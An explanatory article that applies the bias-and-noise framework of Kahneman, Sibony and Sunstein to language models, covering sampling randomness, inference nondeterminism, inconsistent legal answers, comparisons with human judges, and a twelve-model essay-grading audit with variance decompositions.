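# Noise in the judgments of language models and of the people they advise

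## Bias, noise and its three parts, and where each appears in a language model

In the study of judgment, noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. For example, two underwriters might price the same risk differently, or a judge might give a shorter sentence on Monday than they would have given on Friday. *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, popularised the idea and dealt mainly with people. Organisations now put many of the same questions to large language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another and can also give different answers to the same question.

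A judgment in this sense is something like a measurement in which the mind is the instrument, a comparison Sunstein made on a University of Chicago podcast about the book. Some judgments are predictions, such as whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and these have a right answer, at least in principle. Others are evaluations, such as what grade an essay deserves, and for these it is harder to say what would count as an error.

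### Bias and noise as two parts of error

Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, in one direction, and noise is the scatter around that average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, so an onlooker can guess where the next one will land, while a noisy team's shots scatter over the target.

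The two combine in what the book calls the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose an essay deserves 70 points and five graders give it 74, 76, 78, 80 and 82. Their errors are 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, which average 8, so the bias is 8 points. The grades deviate from their own average of 78 by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The mean of the squared deviations is 8, so the noise is √8, or about 2.8 points. The mean of the squared errors is 72, which equals the squared bias plus the squared noise (64 + 8). This equality always holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation, and the deviations average zero, so the cross term in the squared errors also averages zero.

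Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial" but still extremely important, because it shows that a given amount of noise does as much damage as the same amount of bias. He also suspected that noise is often larger than bias, but that is an empirical guess and does not follow from the equation. In the essay example, bias is much larger than noise.

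Unlike bias, noise can be measured without knowing the right answer. In a noise audit, an organisation has several people who do the same job judge the same realistic cases independently, then measures how much their judgments vary. Kahneman and his colleagues did this at an insurance company whose executives expected the underwriters' figures to vary by about 10 percent. The audit found about 55 percent. The cases usually have to be invented because, according to a University of Cambridge account of recent sentencing research, it is very hard to show that two real cases are similar enough to deserve the same punishment.

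An audit cannot detect bias, though. If five graders all gave the essay 78, their scores would have no noise but would still be 8 points from the correct score.

Kahneman used the word "unwanted" to confine the idea of noise to organisations that want their members' judgments to agree, and was happy for film reviewers to disagree. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that this definition assumes an answer to the hard question of why, if some judges are lenient and others average, the lenient ones are the noisy ones. Strictly, noise is a property of the whole group, and the measure is the same whichever judges one takes to be right. But an organisation that wants to reduce the spread has to decide which judges should change, and for that it needs a standard that the measure doesn't provide.

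### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is all the noise in a group of judges who could have received the same case. Level noise is the part of it that comes from differences between judges' averages, because some judges are harsher than others across all cases. Pattern noise is the variation between judges that remains after subtracting those averages. For example, one judge may be hard on fraud and easy on robbery, while a colleague does the opposite. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's judgments of the same case at different times.

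(The book uses "pattern noise" more broadly, with occasion noise inside it, and has the name "stable pattern noise" for the rest. It is easier to follow the arithmetic with the two apart.)

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

A made-up example with two judges and two cases, in years of prison:

| | Fraud | Robbery | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
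| Judge B | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The judges' averages are one year either side of 6, so level noise is 1. If the judges differed only in severity, Judge B would give two years more than Judge A in both cases. The gap is actually four years for fraud and zero for robbery, so each sentence is one year away from what severity alone would predict, and pattern noise is also 1. To check this, the fraud sentences are each two years from their mean, which gives a variance of 4, and the robbery sentences are equal, which gives a variance of 0. The average variance is 2, which equals 1² + 1². If each judge's sentences also varied by a year up or down from day to day, occasion noise would add another 1 to this sum, and system noise would be √3, or about 1.7 years.

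The book's best-known illustration comes from *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), which surveyed 264 US federal judges in the autumn of 1979. Interviewers visited the judges in their chambers with sixteen invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, each consisting of seven facts (the offender's age, criminal record and so on), and asked what sentence the offender should actually serve. The published analysis covers 208 of the judges. The average prison term was seven years. Two judges picked at random differed by more than 3.5 years on the same case, according to a newspaper essay by the book's authors, excerpted on Deric Bownds' MindBlog (2021). All the judges agreed on prison in only three of the sixteen cases.

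Clancy and colleagues also worked out where the variation in prison terms came from. Differences between the cases accounted for 45 percent of the variance, and the judges' general severity, which is level noise, accounted for 21 percent. The remaining 34 percent was interaction between judges and cases. Of this, they traced 22.8 percentage points to particular judges giving particular facts more or less weight, which is pattern noise. Half of that pattern noise came from the judges' disagreement about how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery. Differences between the cases explained only 4 percent of the variance in fines and 1 percent of the variance in supervised time.

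Kahneman's slides at the National Academies describe pattern noise as the largest of the three. In this study it is only slightly larger than level noise if one counts just the traced part, and clearly larger if one adds the rest of the interaction. The study could not measure occasion noise separately, because each judge sentenced each case once. Much of it seems likely to be in the figures already, counted as other kinds of noise. For example, a judge who did all sixteen cases in one ninety-minute interview on a bad day would simply look severe. Clancy and colleagues concluded instead that their figures probably understated the disparity. The cases also gave little detail and used extreme values (no record, or twelve arrests), and the researchers offered the numbers as indications, not as measures of real sentencing.

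The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes a 1974 study in which some judges treated drug traffickers relatively leniently and white-collar offenders harshly, while others did the reverse. As an example of occasion noise, the Chicago podcast cites a study of 1.5 million judicial decisions, which found that judges ruled more harshly in the days after the local football team had lost.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

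A language model starts from a prompt: the question, plus whatever instructions and documents come with it. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

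Temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. If a model can answer only "yes", with a score of 2, or "no", with a score of 1, the probability of "yes" is 88 percent at temperature 0.5, 73 percent at 1 and 62 percent at 2. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The answer should then be "yes" every time, though in practice some variation can remain. Chance can affect a longer answer at more points, and each drawn word becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. A different word early on can therefore lead to a different line of reasoning and a different verdict.

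The model stays the same from run to run. Punya Mishra, an education researcher, found unexplained variation in scores from a language model. He points out that with human graders, one would blame mood or a missed breakfast. Since neither explanation applies to a model, he saw no choice but to attribute the variation to the process that generates the text.

This makes occasion noise easier to study in models than in people, because anyone can repeat the question and the model has no memory of the earlier run unless someone supplies it. It also means that setting the temperature to zero hides the model's uncertainty without reducing it. The model in the example would answer "yes" every time, but the underlying probability of "yes" would still be 73 percent.

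### The three kinds of noise in models

With each model in the place of one judge, the taxonomy carries over fairly directly:

| Kind of noise | Among human judges | Among language models | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | One judge is harsher over all cases | One model's average score is lower than another's | Compare averages over the same cases |
| Pattern | Judges differ over which cases deserve harshness | Models differ over which cases score low, once averages are equal | Compare models case by case, averaging over repeated runs |
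| Occasion | One judge decides the same case differently on another day | One model answers the same prompt differently on another run | Repeat the identical prompt |

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, splits the variance in its scores along these lines. Most of the evidence comes from model graders, language models that people use to score or compare pieces of work. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures occasion noise and reports that an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts flipped between runs at temperature 1. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, provides an example of level noise. On one measure, a Mistral model gave the same outputs an average score of 0.898, while GPT-4o mini gave them 0.823. Scores in *MÖVE* varied two to four times as much between models as between runs of one model. That comparison combines level and pattern noise, so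 it cannot be used to distinguish a strict model from one with unusual preferences.

The effect of rewording a prompt is harder to classify. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) describes a test that added slang, typos and similar clutter to the texts that model graders had to compare. The locally run models always chose the most probable token, so only the change in the text could change a verdict. One Llama model still changed about 12 percent of its verdicts when the wording became more informal. The same rewording will flip the same verdict every time, which resembles the stable quirks of pattern noise, but the effect can still be occasion noise. A judge's reaction to a lost football match may be just as regular, and it counts as occasion noise because the match has nothing to do with the case and happens to fall on one day and not another. By that test, rewording is occasion noise where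 many users each phrase the question in their own way. Where an organisation has fixed one prompt for everybody, the wording no longer varies, and its effects become part of how that model treats cases.

New versions raise a similar problem, because a provider may replace a model without changing the name of the service. It is probably better to treat each version as a separate judge wherever one can tell which version gave the answer. A new version can have a different average and respond differently to particular cases, as a new colleague would. To the user, the two versions look like one judge who has changed over time, which would make the difference between them occasion noise. Repeating the same question on a single day will not reveal the change.

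An organisation that uses one model for everything has no level noise inside it, because there is only one average. But it may have chosen that model for its price, and another model would have given different results. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that changing the model grader alters which of the compared systems comes out ahead. If the chosen model is 5 points harsher than the average model, the error equation counts those 5 points as level noise across all the organisations that might have picked it, and as bias inside the one that did. If organisations pick their models at random, the expected squared error is the same as if each case went to a random model. Using one model is fairer to applicants to the same organisation because they all face the same severity, but they also all face the same mistakes.

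Averaging the answers of several models would help, provided their errors are independent, which is in some doubt. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, three cheaper graders all disagreed with a human voter on 15.8 percent of comparisons, against the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements were independent. But each comparison had only one human vote, and an unusual vote can make all three graders disagree with it, so the figure does not establish that the models share an error.

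### The claim that algorithms are free of noise

In 2021 Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein considered all mechanical decision-making free of noise, from a simple rule ("hire anyone who completed high school") to artificial intelligence. Sunstein said on the Chicago podcast that algorithms and machine learning "spit out the same answer every time". He said they might be biased or ridiculous, but the noise problem was gone.

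A fixed formula removes occasion noise, along with the differences between the people who would otherwise have decided. A bail algorithm, for example, calculates a risk score from a few set facts about a defendant, such as age and previous arrests, and the same facts always give the same score. Two courts with different formulas can still disagree about the same defendant. Even a checklist can remove much of the noise. Kahneman's example was the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's health on a few set signs and, he said, almost eliminates noise among physicians.

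Unlike the formula, a language model usually draws its words at random. It also takes free text, which two clerks will phrase differently, where a formula has boxes to fill in. The *Michigan Law Review* piece argued more broadly that chance enters the training of machine-learning models, so the same data can produce two different models, and that a model trained on noisy human decisions may learn the noise as well. According to the piece, such a model could still be called noiseless because it is consistent, but then its lower noise comes with more bias.

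Sunstein has since returned to the subject in a book, *Imperfect Oracle*. According to Harvard Law School's report of a talk he gave on it, he described AI's predictive powers as noise-free, and Lawfare introduced a podcast interview with him in similar terms. His examples at Harvard were again bail decisions and medical predictions, where an algorithm estimates a risk from recorded data. The 2021 view still holds up well for those cases, but it does not apply to a chatbot that someone asks, in their own words, what sentence a defendant should get.

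## Legal questions asked again, reworded, and compared with human judges

Legal questions are a demanding test of whether a chatbot gives the same answer twice, because a court has to name a winner however close the case is. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and a paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names, because the models being tested had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. They then put each question to three models 20 times, in identical words and with the temperature at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

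| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The chance that two lawyers get opposite answers to the same question is a good deal lower than the share of questions that are unstable. A question counts as unstable whether its 20 runs split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10, and even on an evenly split question two runs agree half the time. Two runs of Gemini would therefore disagree on at most about 25 percent of the questions, and two runs of Claude on at most about 5 percent. But 20 runs will miss some instability. If a model names the less likely winner 5 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that it never does so in 20 runs.

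A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One question, for example, depended on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than the state's interest required, and each of the three models concluded that it did on some runs but not on others.

The three models overlapped only slightly in which questions made them unstable. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with the 11.5 expected by chance. They tended to pick the same winners, agreeing with each other in 70 to 79 percent of comparisons but with the courts only about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the cause may be similar training or summaries that favoured one side. A slanted summary would push every model the same way, so a lawyer who checked one model's answer against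 another's would be falsely reassured.

The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 runs per task on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, again with settings meant to maximise consistency. Answers to multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge were consistent 97 to 100 percent of the time. On analysis tasks, which applied the law to new facts, consistency ranged across models from 62 to 92 percent for simpler tasks and from 17 to 61 percent for complex ones. On research tasks, where the models had to find and cite authorities, it ranged from 21 to 75 percent for simpler tasks and was below 26 percent for every model on complex ones. This measure is stricter than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's because the reasoning has to match as well as the outcome, so a model can score low even if it usually favours the same party.

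### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so any variation must come from the scores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding combined with the way servers group users' requests.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, adds the other 4, and rounds to 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds 1000, and rounds 1008 to 1010.

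A language model's scores come from a huge number of such additions. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions. A busier server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different scores. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

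Engineers had commonly blamed varying results on parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. He found that this plays no part when a model generates text, and that an identical batch gives an identical result. The batch depends on how many other people are using the server, which the user can't predict.

To see how much this matters, He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then rewrote the relevant software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test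 with a smaller model.

The fix has limits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors affect the answers, as well as batch size. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain.

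This is pure occasion noise, since server load has no more to do with a lawsuit than a football result does. The National Law Review argues that human inconsistency follows identifiable patterns, such as fatigue or political views, while AI inconsistency is random and has no discernible trigger. But server load is a trigger, even if users can't see it. Political views are also a poor comparison, because they differ between judges but change little from day to day. They produce level and pattern noise, which models also have.

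### Changing the words of the question

Two lawyers with the same problem will word their questions to a chatbot differently. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. Another judge might have described the trampoline and asked whether the policy covered installing it.

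The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel argued in 2024 that models could interpret contracts more consistently and cheaply than courts. They tested this on five scenarios with 20 machine-written paraphrases of each. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that Choi (2025) extended the test to 2,000 paraphrases of each scenario and found the models unreliable, in ways that varied with the model, its training and how its answer was read off. Some machine-written paraphrases may change the meaning, in which case a different answer could be right.

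Purushothama and colleagues therefore wrote nine fixed versions of the question and applied them to 138 insurance scenarios. Some versions asked whether the policy covered the loss, with "yes or no" or "no or yes" at the end. Others asked whether it did *not* cover the loss, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Two versions offered options A and B in opposite orders. Testing 15 models gave 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, and the model gave the same verdict in all nine versions in only nine of those combinations.

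Much of this inconsistency probably has little to do with legal interpretation. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would split its verdicts five to four on every scenario, because some versions reverse the meaning of "yes". The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. Most of the 15 models were small, none was a reasoning model, and the researchers read the verdict from the first token, so the models could not work through a double negative before answering. GPT-4 did much better. It gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 scenarios, but the same verdict in all nine for only five scenarios. The study also did not measure how rewording affects people's answers, and some people would probably be confused by "do you disagree that John is not covered".

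### Less variation than human judges

Several studies have found that models vary much less than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (University of Haifa, 2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) also found, on a larger scale, that the models' judgments were far less noisy than people's. Their six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions and gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same short cases as laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models did not compromise between law and fairness as people do. They largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal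 rules when instructed to decide by justice. Their consistency therefore depends on keeping the instruction fixed. Two courts using the same model could get opposite results wherever law and justice conflict if their prompts differed by one sentence.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago used GPT-4o to repeat experiments that other researchers had run on US federal judges. GPT-4o decided an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges had also decided. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had, whereas the judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent.

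Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger hurt in a friend's car. According to the blog Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a strict rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result 100 percent of the time, and the judges 52 percent. If the judges' rate was the same in every version, two judges picked at random would have disagreed about half the time, the maximum possible for a question with two answers.

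### Distance from the average judge

The Haifa study also concludes that the models can be more accurate than judges. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, it uses the judges' average as the benchmark, and all the models were closer to that average than the judges were. The study treats closeness to the average as a minimal standard, and argues that a model that beats the judges on it must also be closer than they are to any plausible correct sentence.

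The error equation shows why this doesn't follow. Measured from their own average, the judges have no bias by definition, so their mean squared distance is just their noise squared, *s*². A model whose average sentence is *b* years from the judges' average, and whose own noise is *v*, has a mean squared distance of *b*² + *v*². It therefore beats the judges whenever

b² + v² < s²

Suppose the judges' sentences average 8 years, with a noise of 3 years. A model that always answers 6 years has no noise and is 2 years from that average, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, as would a program that printed "6 years" without reading the case file.

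Now suppose that the correct sentence is 10 years. The model's squared error is 4², or 16. The judges' average squared error is 3² for noise plus 2² for bias, or 13. The model is closer than a typical judge to the judges' average but further from the correct sentence, because it differs from that average in the wrong direction, away from 10 years. Less noise does reduce error if the bias stays the same, and the models may well have been better than a typical judge, but the measure counts consistency as accuracy.

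### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain why the studies' results differ. GPT-4o was unstable on 43 percent of the split appeals, but in Katz and Zamir's experiments it was far less noisy than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested both in those experiments and by the National Law Review, which found no model consistent on more than 61 percent of complex analysis tasks.

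Much of the difference comes from the kind of question. Posner and Saran's cases have an answer that a careful reader can derive from the legal materials, and Katz and Zamir told the models which consideration to follow. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases in which experienced judges had disagreed after reading full briefs. Their test also has no human figure for comparison, because nobody asked the appeals judges to decide the same case 20 times. The dissents show that the judges' decisions varied too, at least from one judge to another.

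Hard questions don't explain the Haifa result, though, since sentencing someone for a violent crime is a matter of judgment. The comparison may be unfair, because repeated runs of one model contain only occasion noise, while a group of 123 judges has all three kinds. A fairer test would compare one model's runs with one judge's decisions on different days, or a group of models with a group of judges.

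Models can disagree widely with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. Each model is very consistent, but if half of all clients asked one and half the other, more than nine-tenths of the variance in the advice would come from the choice of model. A noise audit would classify nearly all of this variation as level noise, which a test of either model alone would miss.

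The age of the models also matters, because most of those in the legal tests date from 2024 and 2025, and several have since had successors. For late 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on repeatability. This Google DeepMind test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, and solved every family when they had several tries. But on average they got all the variants right on every run in only 85.8 percent of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent, as Rojas reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026).

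These figures probably understate how reliable the best models are on a simple legal question. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered wrong earlier in 2026, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Every question in the exam has an obvious right answer, so a high score is little evidence of how reliably a model would judge a case that divided an appeals court. Newer models might be steadier on such cases too, but *Humanity's First Exam* can't show whether they are.

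### Noise or discretion

If judges follow the law only 52 percent of the time, they may be careless, or the test may miss part of their job. *Silicon Formalism* defines an error as a departure from the law, but also accepts that where the law is a standard, a judge who departs from its surface reading may be using the discretion the standard allows.

Part of this argument is about whether sympathy ought to count, which is a separate question from noise. A judge who is gentler with a sympathetic defendant treats two different cases differently, and if every judge did this to the same extent, it would create no noise. Posner thinks there may be some value in letting sympathy count. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" and pointed out that they apply rules as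 rigidly as the models do.

Different results from two judges on the same facts are harder to defend, because no detail of the case can justify the difference. The best defence is probably that lawmakers often choose a vague standard on purpose and leave the weighing to whoever hears the case. Disagreement also helps courts correct the law. The US Supreme Court takes cases partly to resolve conflicts between lower courts, and if every court relied on one model that always interpreted an unclear rule the same way, fewer conflicts would draw attention to the rule. The harm from disagreement falls on the people in court, who each get one judge and gain nothing from the variety among the others.

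This defence works much better for pattern noise than for occasion noise. A judge who takes fraud more seriously than a colleague can give reasons in an opinion, and a higher court can reject them. Nobody gives reasons for letting a sentence depend on the day of the week or on how busy a server was. Courts already treat deliberately deciding a case by chance as misconduct. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge, James Shull, who lost his post for tossing a coin to resolve a child custody case.

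Posner nevertheless said in the lecture that if a case could go either way, he would rather have a person "flip the coin so we can argue about it". He worries that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, so the losing side would have no reliable reasons to dispute. That is a reason to have a person answer for the decision, but it would apply equally if all the judges agreed.

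## Twelve models grade the same essays

In most of the legal tests, models picked a winner, so the results show how often models disagree but not by how much. Essay marks show the size of each disagreement in points. In the audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba graded 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the total of marks for five skills. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had already scored.

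The researcher fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The whole project took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460, so most schools could afford a similar audit before adopting an AI grader.

### Why correlation cannot detect severity

Each Brazilian essay came with a human mark from the website where the student had submitted it for correction. Llama 3.3, the only lenient model, graded 30 points above these marks on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below them. The same essay would therefore score 219 points lower, on average, with Sonnet than with Llama.

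The usual test of an automated grader is its correlation with human marks, and on that test the two models look almost the same. The correlation was .50 for Llama, .53 for Sonnet, and between .47 and .56 for all twelve models. Correlation depends only on how far each mark lies above or below the grader's own average. If a grader takes *c* points off every essay, its average also falls by *c*, so none of those distances change:

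corr(x − c, y) = corr(x, y)

A teacher who only wants to rank essays can ignore a grader's severity, but severity matters when an exam has a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays in the sample passed with human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. The researcher also expected severity to change which models agreed best with humans, and so distort the choice of grader, but found no evidence of this. The test could have missed small effects.

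On each of four English writing tasks, the two trained human raters' averages differed by 1 percent of the scale or less, while the models' averages spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. Eleven graders will naturally have a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the models' severity was 8 to 15 times that of the human pair. Every model was harsher than the raters on every task. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the raters were trained to apply a common standard, while the models only got a written guide. Rewording that guide changed which models were harshest in English, but made little difference in Portuguese.

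### The three kinds of noise in points

Because every model graded every Brazilian essay three times, the researcher could split the variance of the marks by source:

| Source of variation | Variance | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between topics | 14,552 | None |
| Models' average severity | 4,048 | Level |
| Models' reactions to particular essays | 3,471 | Pattern |
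| Models' reactions to particular topics | 245 | Pattern |
| Repeated runs of the same model | 1,877 | Occasion |

Square roots turn these variances into points. The results below are calculations from the audit's figures and do not appear in the audit itself.

level noise = √4,048 ≈ 64

pattern noise = √(3,471 + 245) ≈ 61

occasion noise = √1,877 ≈ 43

system noise = √(4,048 + 3,716 + 1,877) ≈ 98

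For comparison, the essays themselves differ with a standard deviation of about 121 points. The choice of model and run therefore affects a grade almost as much as the essay does.

Suppose a school wants to reduce the noise and can pay for ten gradings per essay. It could run one model ten times or ten models once each:

ten runs of one model = √(4,048 + 3,716 + 1,877/10) ≈ 89

one run each of ten models = √(9,641/10) ≈ 31

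Running one model repeatedly reduces only occasion noise, which was the smallest of the three kinds of noise. Even unlimited runs would leave 88 points. Using ten models works much better, provided they differ from the average model independently of one another.

But the 31 points measure scatter around the average model, which may itself be wrong. The twelve severities in the audit average −88, so the mean grade from all twelve models would still be 88 points below the human marks. For the panel of ten, bias would be nearly three times the noise.

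The figure of 88 depends on the human marks, which are noisy too. The collection gives one mark per essay and doesn't record who gave it or how many people were involved. Perhaps the websites were generous and the models were closer to the official standard. The 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient models would be the same whatever the correct marks were.

### Consistency without accuracy

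Much of the occasion noise came from the temperature setting, which was 0.7 in the main runs. When the researcher regraded some of the essays at temperature zero, the run-to-run variance fell by 38 to 100 percent, depending on the model. Average severity changed by at most 9 points for any model, so harsh graders remained harsh but gave more consistent grades from run to run.

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026), a Khan Academy study, tested whether repeated scoring improves accuracy. Four models scored 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematical reasoning. Three trained people also scored each conversation. A majority vote of seven runs was not significantly more accurate than a single run. Each model's scores already agreed almost perfectly across runs (kappa of .89 to .97), so a model that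 misread the scoring guide would usually misread it the same way all seven times. Agreement with the human majority was only .70 to .76 for a single run at temperature 1.

Frohn's results also count against using temperature zero by default. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, had a kappa of .56 with the human scores at temperature zero and .75 at temperature 1. The larger models hardly changed. More reasoning before the answer helped some models, raising GPT-5.4's kappa from .70 to .76, but the two smaller GPT models got worse at the low reasoning setting.

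### New versions

In the essay audit, all five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a model showed a shift in severity too large to be chance. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points harsher from 4.5 to 4.6. Nova Lite became 125 points more lenient, Llama 71 points harsher, and Claude Opus 19 points harsher. Two models picked at random would typically differ by about 90 points (√2 × 64), so two of these upgrades changed the marks more than switching to an unrelated model typically would. This supports treating each version as a separate judge.

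If a school regraded the same essays after the second Sonnet upgrade, its students would appear to do 133 points worse. The researcher had predicted that such shifts would leave the usual agreement statistics unchanged, but agreement changed in four of the five cases. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only eleven models graded the English essays.

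### What the remedies left unrepaired

The researcher then tested several remedies, without registering these tests in advance. One was to have people mark a small set of anchor essays, then adjust all the model's other marks by the average difference between its marks and theirs on that set. This reduced the models' typical error (root mean squared error) from 191 points to 167 with ten anchor essays and to 160 with a hundred.

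Anchoring corrects both level noise and the shared offset, which a panel can't do. But even with anchoring, Nova Lite put 26 percent of essays on the wrong side of the 600-point pass mark, wrongly failing 10 percent and wrongly passing 16 percent. This is partly because a model's severity can depend on the quality of the essay, so a single adjustment doesn't fit all essays. On two of the four English tasks, models graded weak essays relatively leniently and strong ones relatively harshly, and on another they did the opposite.

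The noise in the variance table explains little of the remaining 160 points. The researcher averaged three runs per model, so pattern and occasion noise together should come to about 66 points (√(3,716 + 1,877/3)). That leaves a difference from the human marks of roughly 145 points (√(160² − 66²)) that the models have in common. Some of this must be noise in the human marks, since even the trained raters of the English essays correlated with each other at only .62 to .77. The rest would be errors that the models share. The audit can't separate the two, and adding more models wouldn't remove either.

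Regrading 20 anchor essays after an upgrade would have caught four of the five version shifts at least 86 percent of the time. Catching the 19-point Opus shift would have required about 100 essays.

The last remedy was to ask for each skill's mark in a separate call, which roughly halved halo, the tendency of one overall impression to affect the marks for every skill. In an early comparison, models appeared to show more halo than trained people, but the result reversed when the researcher compared both on the same essays, and the question remains open.

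### Other kinds of judgment

The split between level and pattern noise looks similar in a different task. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and the clarity of management's answers. On average, 34 percent of the variance came from differences between calls, 33 percent from level noise, and 32 percent from the models' differing reactions to particular calls. Each model scored each call only once, at temperature zero, so the 32 percent includes any remaining occasion noise.

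Clear instructions helped less than one might expect. Differences between calls explained 74 percent of the variance for sentiment, but only 4 percent for a measure whose instructions specified exactly which kinds of words to count and what to divide by. Language models are bad at counting words in long texts, so this may reflect errors in applying the rule more than disagreement about it.

When a grader only has to pick the better of two answers, the noise is concentrated in a minority of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two small OpenAI models, now old, on 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality, with 50 runs per pair. On average, 13.6 percent of the runs went against the majority verdict. The median was only 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, but the rate was above 20 percent for 28 percent of the pairs. Because the models were old and the answers close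 in quality, the average is probably too high for an ordinary comparison with a current model. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

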